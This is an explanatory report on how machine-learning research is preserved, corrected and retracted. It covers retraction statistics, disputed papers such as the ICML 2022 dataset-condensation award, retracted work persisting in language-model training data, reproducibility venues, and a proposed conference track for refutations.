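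The dispute returned in 2018, when Nature's publisher announced *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a subscription journal. Researchers organised a boycott, arguing that the field did not need a new closed-access journal. The journal launched anyway in January 2019, and in 2021 it had the highest impact factor (a measure of average citations) of 144 journals in artificial intelligence.

Authors can pay a fee to make their article free to read, and the journal encourages them to post preprints, which it links to from the article. The boycott failed to stop the journal, but a reader without a subscription can often find a free version of its papers. That version may differ from the final one because authors don't always update a preprint after peer review.

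#### Whether free papers last longer

Free access makes a paper easier to preserve. Libraries, search engines and individuals can save copies without negotiating with the publisher, and no paywall blocks web crawlers, but nobody is obliged to save the paper. Subscription publishers often pay to put their journals in preservation networks such as CLOCKSS and Portico, which store copies and make them available if the publisher goes out of business or drops a journal. LOCKSS, a related system, lets libraries hold their own copies and compare them to detect damage.

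A small free journal may be run by a few volunteers on a university web server. If the editors leave and the university closes the site, the journal can disappear, as some have. Subscription journals can disappear too, but their publishers have paying customers who expect access to past issues. Arrangements for keeping copies therefore matter more to an article's survival than whether the journal charges readers.

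Most machine-learning papers are fairly safe from loss, because they exist both in conference proceedings and on arXiv, and many readers have copies. Their code and data are less safe. In *The Rise of GitHub in Scholarly Publications* (2022), Escamilla, Klein and colleagues found no effort comparable to CLOCKSS or Portico for preserving the code and data that papers cite. Software Heritage has since collected more of the code, but not the weights and datasets. Research that appears only on a company's website or a forum is free to read, but its survival may depend on the site's owner and on whether the Wayback Machine saved it.

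## Correction and retraction

Archives preserve incorrect papers as well as correct ones. When someone finds a serious mistake after publication, how likely readers are to hear about it depends largely on where the paper appeared.

### What each venue can do

Journals have the strongest powers to correct or retract papers. Their editors can publish an erratum, which corrects part of a paper, or a retraction, which is a formal notice that nobody should rely on the paper. Editors can retract a paper even if its authors object. Journals also have standard ways for readers to submit critical comments on published papers.

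Journals act slowly and seldom retract papers for honest mistakes. *Artificial intelligence in the retraction spotlight* (2026) examined 335 retracted journal articles about AI. The median time from publication to retraction was 550 days. Authors requested the retraction in only five cases, and journals or outside audits started nearly all the others. In 157 cases, the stated reasons included compromised peer review, which usually means that someone manipulated the review process. Another 127 notices listed several possible faults without specifying which applied. Only one notice gave statistical errors as the reason. Honest errors must be far more common, so journals presumably deal with most of them through errata or not at all.

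On arXiv, authors can post a corrected version of a paper or withdraw it. Authors normally start this process, rather than moderators. Readers can see from the version dates when a correction was posted, but anyone who saved the first version may keep using it.

The large machine-learning conferences have the weakest procedures for correcting or retracting papers, according to Schaeffer and colleagues. They have no editorial board that can remove a flawed paper, and no way for authors or critics to attach an erratum. Nothing can compel authors to withdraw an accepted paper, and they rarely do so voluntarily, even when they acknowledge a mistake. The evidence that authors can't be compelled comes from NeurIPS's 2025 instructions for reviewers and chairs, which deal mainly with choosing papers, so organisers might still act in an extreme case.

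Some errors come to light just after a paper enters the proceedings, when the conference can no longer use its easiest remedy, rejection. Hicsonmez and colleagues cite a January 2026 analysis by GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection software, which reported 100 invented references in papers that NeurIPS had accepted for 2025. ICLR, by contrast, dealt with the same problem by rejecting submissions.

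### Four disputed papers

In 2022, ICML gave an Outstanding Paper award to "Privacy for Free: How does Dataset Condensation Help Privacy?" by Tian Dong, Bo Zhao and Lingjuan Lyu. Dataset condensation replaces a large training set with a much smaller artificial one that trains a model nearly as well. The paper claimed that models trained on the condensed data would be accurate and private.

Nicholas Carlini, Vitaly Feldman and Milad Nasr replied in a preprint the same year. As Schaeffer and colleagues summarise it, the reply made three objections:

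- In statistical tests, the method protected privacy no better than a naive baseline.
- A standard method that many researchers already used was better.
- The mathematical argument assumed something stronger than the result it was meant to prove, so the proof established nothing.

The last objection doesn't depend on any experiment, so reviewers could in principle have raised it before the award. Anyone who looks up later work citing the paper can easily find the reply. But someone who reads only the paper in the proceedings will see an award-winning result with no warning about the objections to it.

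The 2014 paper by Quoc Le and Tomas Mikolov that introduced Doc2Vec, a method for turning a whole document into a list of numbers, has nearly 14,000 citations. Schaeffer and colleagues report that Mikolov has said publicly that his co-author's results were not reproducible. He did not say so in an erratum or a follow-up paper, and readers have to piece the story together from comments scattered across the internet. Raff and Farris have done this, but few people who cite Doc2Vec are likely to have read their account.

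The third case is a mistake in a formula. In 2020, an OpenAI paper on training models to summarise texts used a technique called best-of-*n*, in which a model writes *n* answers and a scoring program picks the best. Researchers want to know how far this moves the model's answers from its usual ones, and they measure the distance with a quantity called KL divergence. The paper treated the following formula as exact:

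KL = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

Later papers showed that this is only an upper limit. Suppose a model always gives the same answer. Choosing the best of ten identical answers changes nothing, so the true distance is zero, but the formula gives

ln 10 − 9/10 ≈ 1.4

The formula is nearly exact when a model almost never repeats an answer, as with long texts, so the mistake may have done little harm. But several other studies relied on the formula, and Schaeffer and colleagues know of nobody who has checked whether those studies' results change. The correction appeared in ordinary research papers, and readers of the 2020 paper still have to find it for themselves.

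The fourth case is a preprint on AI and scientific discovery. MIT rescinded its support for the paper in May 2025, as Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2025) reported. A university is neither the author nor the publisher of a preprint, so it can disown the work but cannot correct it. People who follow research misconduct will have heard about MIT's decision in the news, but someone who opens the preprint will learn of it only if the author or the server adds a notice.

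Schaeffer and colleagues admit that they rely on anecdotes because there is little systematic evidence about criticism after publication. Some of their other examples are disputes they took part in. The cases show that corrections can fail to reach readers, but not how often this happens.

### What a low retraction rate means

Hicsonmez and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nag, Roy and Sudhier that found a retraction rate of 0.05 per cent, or one in 2,000, for publications on AI and machine learning. At that rate, two or three of the 5,290 main-track papers from NeurIPS 2025 would eventually be retracted. Counting more conference papers lowers the rate, because they are very seldom retracted.

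A low rate can mean either that a field produces few bad papers or that it rarely retracts them. The rate is the product of three shares: papers bad enough to retract, bad papers that somebody exposes, and exposed papers that the publisher then retracts. Two invented fields show the problem:

0.1% × 50% × 100% = 0.05%

2% × 50% × 5% = 0.05%

A retraction rate depends on how often bad papers are retracted as well as how many there are. One field could have twenty times as many bad papers as another and still have the same retraction rate. A venue that never retracts anything has a rate of zero, however bad its papers are.

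Machine learning is probably closer to the second field. At the ICML 2026 reproduction event, 23 per cent of the papers tested had at least one claim that was falsified or contested. Most of these papers would not deserve retraction, and some of the falsifications were wrong. But if even one in a hundred of these papers did, the rate would be 0.23 per cent, more than four times the reported figure.

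As a rough comparison, *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (2026) followed about 10.5 million biomedical papers and found that publishers retracted 0.041 per cent of them between February 2024 and October 2026. That is nearly as high as the AI figure, although it covers less than three years and excludes earlier retractions. Biomedicine may produce more fraudulent papers, correct its literature better, or both.

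#### Research that uses AI in other fields

Many retractions described as AI retractions concern studies in medicine, education or engineering that used AI as a tool or studied its effects, rather than research on machine learning itself. For example, Retraction Watch linked to a report about the retraction of a study that claimed ChatGPT improved learning.

*When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) compared research that used AI methods with other research in a collection of 227 million scholarly works. The work using AI had a substantially higher retraction rate overall, but there was no such difference in computer science and some other physical sciences and engineering fields. The overall rate is therefore a poor guide to papers that propose new learning methods.

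A single year can also account for much of the total. Of the 335 retractions in *Artificial intelligence in the retraction spotlight*, 155 took place in 2023. Most of the retracted articles (273) had appeared in special issues, which collect papers on one theme.

### Retracted papers that stay in use

Even a formal retraction often fails to reach the people and programs that use a paper. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, looked for retracted papers in peS2o, a public collection of scientific texts for training language models. He searched for 38,422 papers from all fields that had been retracted before December 2022, and matched them by title and year. This produced 12,651 matches. In a check of 150 of them, 145 were correct, which gives an estimate of

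12,651 × 145/150 ≈ 12,229

Almost a third of the retracted papers were in the collection. In health and biology, the share was nearly half. In 115 of the 145 confirmed cases, or 79 per cent, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction.

Gracia relied on an AI model for nearly all the reading and checking, and he co-founded a company that develops the measurement tool he used. He also published his data and reported the checks that failed. His study shows what the collection contains, but not that the collection causes language models to repeat false claims.

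Human authors also overlook retractions. Gracia randomly sampled papers retracted at least two years earlier and found 397 of them in OpenAlex, a free index of research. Of these, 212 (53 per cent) were cited by at least one work published a year or more after the retraction. OpenAlex had marked 392 of the 397 as retracted, so the information was available to anyone who checked. Some later citations may be warnings about the paper, but none of the 24 that Gracia could confirm mentioned the retraction, and 15 relied on the paper's results.

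Labels can help language models identify corrected text. In a separate test, Gracia showed five models the original and corrected wording of passages from European Union law and asked which applied. Without labels, the models chose the corrected wording 53 per cent of the time, little better than guessing. When each passage had a date and a label identifying the correction, the four larger models were right at least 99 per cent of the time.

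Developers could add retraction notices to training data in a similar way, although Gracia did not test whether that would work. Most disputed machine-learning papers have no retraction notice. Formal notices also let researchers trace work that relied on a bad paper. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* identified 218,561 biomedical papers that cited at least one retracted paper. Nobody could compile such a list for conference papers whose only correction is a blog post.

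### Where researchers publish reproductions

A researcher who tests someone else's result can publish the outcome in a few places. *ReScience C*, a free journal founded in 2015 by Nicolas Rougier and Konrad Hinsen, specialises in attempts to repeat computational research with newly written open-source code. Authors and reviewers discuss each submission publicly on GitHub.

The journal also invited scientists to reproduce their own articles from at least ten years earlier. Thirty-five researchers proposed to reproduce 43 articles. By August 2020, the journal had published 13 reports, 11 of them describing successes. Researchers whose old code no longer ran may have been less likely to finish a report, so 11 out of 13 is not a reliable success rate.

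For several years, *ReScience C* also published reports from the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which Joelle Pineau started at ICLR in 2018. Participants choose a recent paper from a leading conference or journal and test its main claims. Sinha, Bleeker and colleagues (2023) write in *ML Reproducibility Challenge 2022* that they received 74 reports for the 2022 edition, down from 102 the year before, and accepted 45. Most participants were students taking part as coursework.

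The ML Reproducibility Challenge's *Announcing MLRC 2023* acknowledges weaknesses in this arrangement. Participants tended to choose papers whose experiments would run on a single ordinary GPU, so several teams might test the same paper while those that needed more computing power went unexamined. Many only ran the authors' code and compared the numbers. Few machine-learning researchers followed *ReScience C*, and Google Scholar did not index it properly, so a good report did little for its author's career.

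From 2023, the organisers moved publication to *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* and discouraged simple reruns. They wanted participants to test whether a claim held for other data or models, as Drummond would have preferred. The change probably produces more interesting papers, but leaves less credit for anyone who finds that the released code doesn't give the published score.

The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge became an official NeurIPS track in 2026, according to the challenge's announcement and NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers*. NeurIPS describes the track as an experiment. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* must first accept each paper, and the challenge's committee then checks that it fits the track. Authors present their papers at the conference in Sydney this month, but the papers are not included in the NeurIPS proceedings.

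The track gives reproductions more prestige and explicitly welcomes failures to reproduce a result. But it has only 16 papers, against 7,896 in this year's main track. The call for papers also doesn't provide a way to link a reproduction to the paper it tests, so readers of the original may never find the reproduction.

### A conference track for refutations

Schaeffer and colleagues propose that NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR each create a "Refutations and Critiques" track. David Donoho, a co-author of the proposal, evidently thinks the field needs a formal way to correct its papers as well as frictionless reproducibility.

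Researchers would submit criticism of their own or other people's papers. Reviewers would ask whether the criticism is correct, whether it concerns a central claim, whether it is constructive, and how much it changes the field's understanding. The original paper's authors could respond during the review. The conference would link any accepted critique directly to the original paper.

The track would cover misleading conclusions as well as failed reproductions. Schaeffer and colleagues use research on "model collapse" as an example. Several papers predicted that language models would deteriorate rapidly as they trained on text written by earlier models, but their experiments trained each new model only on the previous one's output. Other researchers, including some of the proposal's authors, kept real data in the mix and found little or no deterioration. Both sets of experiments may be sound,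 and the dispute is about which better matches how future models will be trained.

#### Whether a separate track is needed

Conferences already accept some critical papers, and Agarwal and colleagues' study of unreliable scores in reinforcement learning won an award. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that such papers are harder to get through review, because a reviewer who doesn't care about the original paper will not care about its refutation, and one who worked on the original may be hostile. One researcher they mention chose *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* because it invites reproductions, but still had to argue forcefully with indifferent reviewers.

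A separate track would help with this but would not guarantee readers. Distill published a critique of a well-known paper on adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool a model), and the critique has 2 per cent as many citations as that paper. A link from the original paper would probably bring such a critique more readers than publication in a prestigious venue.

#### Personal attacks and mistaken critiques

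A track for criticism might attract people with grudges or trivial complaints. Schaeffer and colleagues would require submissions to address the research rather than the researchers, and would reject those that raise only minor faults. These disputes already take place on social media, where a large following can matter more than good evidence. Moving some of them to a venue with reviewers and a right of reply would more likely reduce personal attacks than increase them.

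A critique can also be wrong. In 2025, a team reported that the method "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" withstood attacks less well than its inventors had claimed. The team later found errors in its own experiments and revised its conclusions. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest several rounds of discussion between reviewers, critics and the original authors. This is sensible, but it conflicts with a conference's fixed timetable. A journal that reviews all year would suit such exchanges better, and the accepted critiques could be presented at the conference. The reproducibility track already works this way.

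#### The burden on reviewers

Reviewers have to understand both the critique and the original paper. The ML Reproducibility Challenge estimates that a reproduction report takes twice as long to review as an ordinary conference paper. If an ordinary review takes three hours and each of 100 critiques gets four reviewers, the total is

100 × 4 × 6 = 2,400 hours

By the same assumptions, reviewing the 21,575 submissions to the main track of NeurIPS 2025 would take about 259,000 hours, so reviewing the critiques would add less than 1 per cent. Finding reviewers who know the subject well but have no stake in the dispute would be harder.

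The estimate also assumes that people write the critiques. At the ICML 2026 event, participants with coding agents produced thousands of logbooks in less than three weeks. Even a small share of such work, submitted as formal critiques, would overwhelm the track. Organisers would need to limit submissions or require evidence that a person had checked each one.

#### What would remain uncorrected

The proposed track would give conferences no power to retract a paper. A refuted paper would stay in the proceedings and keep any award, with a link to the refutation. For an honest mistake, that may be better than retraction, because readers can see both the claim and what is wrong with it, but it would be too weak a response to invented data.

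Schaeffer and colleagues also want reviewers to favour critiques of influential papers. This would save reviewers' time, but errors in little-known papers would mostly remain unmarked. Conferences could deal with many of these errors with less effort by letting authors attach a dated correction to their own paper.
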